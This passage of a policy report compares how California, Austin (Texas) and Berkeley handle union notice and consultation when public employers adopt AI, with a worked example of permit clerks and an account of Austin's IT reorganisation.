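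None of these laws replaces the notice that AB 2656 would have given. Local unions still have AB 339, which could cover some AI purchases. If a county hires a company whose chatbot answers calls about benefits, it would probably have to give 45 days' notice before asking for bids, because its own call-centre agents already provide that service. It may not have to give notice if it buys software that helps those agents answer calls. This could encourage agencies to buy tools instead of outsourcing, which unions would probably prefer, but it leaves unions without notice of the more common kind of purchase.

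### What state employees have instead

AB 339 covers local agencies, so state employees have no equivalent, though several orders from the governor apply to them. On 21 May 2026 Newsom signed one that his office describes as preparing workers and businesses for possible disruption from AI. State employees are one group among the millions of workers it concerns. An executive order can direct the agencies under the governor, but it doesn't bind cities or counties or replace the state's duty to negotiate with its unions.

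An earlier order, from September 2023, directed state agencies to train employees to use approved generative AI and to set criteria for evaluating how the technology affects the state's workforce. It also called for a report on the uses and risks of generative AI, including risks to government workers. A 2024 law requires agencies to update that report as needed and to consult organisations that represent state employees when they do.

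State unions can use this consultation to raise general concerns, but it covers a report, not particular purchases. Under the same 2024 law, a state agency that uses generative AI to write to someone about benefits or services must tell them so and explain how to reach a human employee. A claimant may therefore learn about a new tool before the union representing the employees who write those letters does.

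Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could withdraw or replace either order. The state's unions could push for the notice bill again under the new governor, or ask for 45 days' notice in their next contracts. A contract would cover only their members, but it could define which tools require notice, and the new governor could not withdraw it by order.

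## Austin: consultation before jobs are cut

In Texas, as in North Carolina, most public employees' unions could not demand to negotiate in response to a notice about AI. Austin's city council nevertheless promised in April 2025 that the city would not use AI to eliminate or significantly change jobs without first consulting the affected employees and their union, Local 1624 of AFSCME. The promise doesn't rule out a smaller workforce, which Jacksonville's leaders openly expect from AI.

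### Why Austin consults instead of bargaining

Texas bars cities from signing collective agreements with unions, and any such contract is void. The main exceptions are for police officers and firefighters, so Austin's clerks, librarians and planners can't get a binding union agreement like Pennsylvania's.

But a city is also an employer, and it can set rules for its own managers without a state labour law. Austin's council can order the city manager, who runs the administration, to warn staff about new software. It can also let a union speak for staff, as long as the city keeps the final decision. A draft resolution that went to the Austin City Council (2026) in January cites a state attorney general's opinion that local governments may hold such "consultations". School districts in Austin and San Antonio already had similar policies.

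In consultation, the city listens to the union and then decides, so the union has no contract to enforce. A council majority can also withdraw the arrangement at any time.

### A promise in April, a plan in December

Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20250424-055* (2025) commits the city to a policy of "no displacement without consultation". It expands an AI policy from February 2024, according to Austin Monitor's *Council looks to expand AI policies, examine energy and water needs* (2025). The city manager must establish the procedures, which need only "explore" giving employees direct notice and letting them contest decisions influenced by AI.

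AFSCME told its members that the resolution requires direct notice and establishes a right to appeal, but this overstates the text on both points. The local radio station KUT (2025) described the vote as ordering a study, which is closer to what the resolution says about them.

The resolution is stricter about surveillance. Managers may not use AI to monitor employees continuously unless the city manager approves it for a narrow purpose, such as safety. They also should not discipline anyone over an AI productivity score unless a human supervisor has verified it and employees knew the criteria in advance. Police officers in California wanted protection from this kind of software.

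The staff's response was due by 7 October 2025 and came 11 weeks late, on 23 December. *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055* (Laake, 2025) devotes several pages to the electricity and water that data centres use, and only a few sentences to the city's workforce. Laake, the city's chief information officer, promised a register of AI systems and said the city would change its procedures for introducing software to include notifying the human resources department and unions. She gave no date for either.

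### Which projects require consultation

The commitment applies when an AI system would eliminate or significantly alter "existing job classifications, duties, or staffing levels". The reference to staffing levels is valuable because it could cover attrition, which Pennsylvania's agreement and probably New York's law allow. But the resolution doesn't define "significantly", and the city's managers decide whether a project meets the test.

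A second policy, which the council approved in February 2026, covers more than AI. The January draft called for a committee of union representatives and the city manager's staff. They would discuss layoffs, reorganisations, budgets and any use of AI or automation that might eliminate jobs or substantially change working conditions. If the final policy kept those topics, the two policies would probably apply to these invented projects as follows:

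| Project | Does the 2025 AI commitment apply? | Is it a topic for the committee? |
|---|---|---|
| Planners get a chat assistant for emails | Probably not | Probably not |
| Software takes over most of what permit clerks check, but all of them keep their jobs | Yes, because their duties change | Yes, if their working conditions change substantially |
| A chatbot answers non-emergency calls, and the city stops replacing operators who leave | Yes, because staffing falls | Yes |
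| The city lays off ten clerks because tax revenue has fallen | No | Yes |

The last row matters because Austin's union could bring up the layoffs for discussion without showing that AI had caused them, whereas a union relying on New York's law would have to show this. Austin's union still could not stop the layoffs.

### From a new tool to a decision

Suppose 12 clerks in Austin check permit applications for missing documents, and the city wants to buy software that would let eight do the work. The city's risk assessment must include a section on the workforce, covering job losses, changes to duties, surveillance and wages, so the department should have to state in writing that four posts are at risk. Laake promised only that the technology and human resources departments would "research and recommend tools and processes" for that section.

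The city then notifies its human resources department and Local 1624. The clerks should also get a plain explanation of what the software does, what data it collects, how it affects their work and how they can object. Laake promised advance communication "when applicable", without explaining when that would be.

Austin has also set no minimum notice period, whereas California's vetoed bill would have required 45 days. Telling the union on a Friday about software that starts on Monday would count as prior notice. The commitment applies only to deploying a system, so the city could sign the contract before telling the union.

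During consultation, the clerks and the union could explain which applications the software is likely to misread. They might also propose moving four clerks to a department with a backlog, or waiting for four to leave. Under the January draft, the city would have to give the committee information it reasonably requested, keep minutes, and report to the council in writing at least twice a year. The minutes would make it harder for managers to deny later that they had been warned.

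The city has not promised to retrain the four clerks. The training in the resolution is for residents who lack digital skills. Laake's list includes a nonprofit's introduction to AI and a Goodwill programme for people who face barriers to work, such as a criminal record. A clerk who lost her job could probably take some of these courses, like any other resident. The union could ask for retraining during consultation, but the city could refuse.

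### If the union objects

The city can go ahead over the union's objections. Neither policy lets the union veto the city's decision or take it to arbitration, and Texas bars public employees from striking. Individual employees keep their rights under the city's civil service rules, which provide for a fair process in hiring, promotion and discipline. Those rules may help a clerk whose manager dismisses her because of an AI score, but they are less likely to help if the city abolishes her post.

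The union's best option is to appeal to the council, where it currently has strong support. All 11 members voted for the consultation policy, according to Y'ALL, City Hall's *Item 36* (2026), and AFSCME's *Now, the workers who run Austin help speak for it too* reports that most council members belong to AFSCME Local 1624. But the union's members are a minority of the city's workforce of at least 13,500. Local 1624 represents nearly 4,900 people, some of whom work for the surrounding county.

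A less friendly council could drop both policies. Local 1624 describes Austin as the first Texas city to "codify" such an agreement, but the council adopted it as a resolution, not as part of the city code. At the same meeting, the Austin City Council (2026) amended the code to create a citywide programme of efficiency assessments to find savings. The council could repeal that amendment too, but the programme still has a slightly firmer legal basis than the duty to consult staff about it.

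AFSCME's more ambitious national policy, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, commits the union to insisting that AI be a mandatory subject of bargaining for federal, state and local government workers. The Texas legislature would have to lift its ban on bargaining before this could happen for Austin's civilian staff.

### What the Texas AI law adds

The state's AI law, House Bill 149, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and adds almost nothing to protect public employees' jobs. Laake's summary describes rules on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and bans on uses of AI such as social scoring by governments. It mentions no duty to consult or retrain staff, or to give unions notice.

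The law's ban on using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully could help employees, but unequal results alone do not prove intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so an employee who believed hiring software had rejected her because of her age could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under this law.

Laake nevertheless wrote that complying with House Bill 149 would fulfil most of the council's resolution. That is plausible for some of the resolution's bans, such as the one on social scoring, but not for its promises to the workforce. If the city focuses mainly on complying with the state law, it could easily neglect consultation, which that law does not require.

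Other Texas laws affect how cities use AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Summary* (2025), from another Texas city, links to House Bill 149 and three others, including House Bill 3512, which requires AI training for many state and local employees. This training may help staff use a tool well, but it doesn't prepare them for a different job if the tool replaces them.

### A first test without AI

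By early December 2026, no AI project was publicly known to have gone through consultation. When the council made its promise, Austin was already using AI to review permit applications, detect wildfires and direct non-emergency calls, so those systems would probably need consultation only if the city expanded them. Managers may also have decided that no new tool changed jobs enough to require consultation.

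The council asked for an annual report that could help settle this. It should list the job classifications that AI has affected, what employees think of the tools, any effects on pay or schedules, and any grievances. Laake's response contained none of this information. New York City's council is still trying to get similar information.

The closest thing to a test is One ATS, a reorganisation of the city's IT staff that did not involve replacing anyone with AI. City Manager T.C. Broadnax wanted to move IT workers from individual departments into a central one. Consultants had found that Austin had 98% more IT staff than similar cities, according to GovTech's *Austin Advances IT Consolidation Despite Union Opposition*. Broadnax had also said the city had 1,500 to 2,000 more employees than comparable cities, a spokesperson told the Austin Chronicle. The union did not believe assurances that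 nobody would lose their job, and the January draft cited the reorganisation as a reason for consultation.

Planning had been under way for months when the council approved the consultation policy on 26 February. A week later, city staff said they would have to incorporate it into the project. The first consultation meeting was set for 1 April. By early May, Broadnax had cut the number of workers to be moved in the first phase to 189, from more than 400 in the original plan, the Austin Chronicle reported. He also promised to preserve their pay, benefits and seniority.

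Consultation may have helped, but the union had also put pressure on the city by holding rallies and using public information requests to obtain memos in which the heads of four large departments raised concerns about the plan. The head of the city's electricity company had warned of "serious risks to grid reliability", according to Austin Chronicle's *City leaders take step back in plan to consolidate IT workers*. Five of the 11 council members had sponsored a resolution to postpone the transfers, and withdrew it only after Broadnax scaled back the plan. A union with less council support would probably have won fewer concessions.

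Local 1624 was still disappointed that the 189 transfers would go ahead, and it urged managers to involve workers earlier next time. But it supported a separate plan to remove duplicate software, which could save up to $142 million a year. The union could have a similar choice with an AI project if it hears about the project early enough to suggest savings that cut fewer jobs.

### Berkeley's principle

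Council members in Berkeley, California, approached the same problem with a statement of values. In *The Berkeley Rule*, Bartlett and Tregub (2026) asked the council in March to endorse ten principles for AI, including "Protect and Prepare Our Workforce". The proposal encourages city staff to consider the principles when they plan, evaluate or oversee AI systems. A council committee had already asked for parts of it to be "less prescriptive".

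A manager who takes a principle like this seriously might still budget for retraining, which Austin's policy doesn't require. But if Berkeley bought the permit software and cut four clerks without telling anyone, its managers could say they had considered the workforce and decided faster permits mattered more, and nobody could show that they had broken a rule.

Austin must notify the clerks and their union before it deploys the software, so if it didn't, the clerks could point to a specific failure. The procedure specifies what triggers it, who must act and what they must do, so others can check whether they did it. However, it sets no deadline or penalty.

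Berkeley's clerks may nevertheless be better protected than Austin's, because under California law their union can negotiate over the effects of such software, whereas Austin's union could only ask the council to keep its promise.
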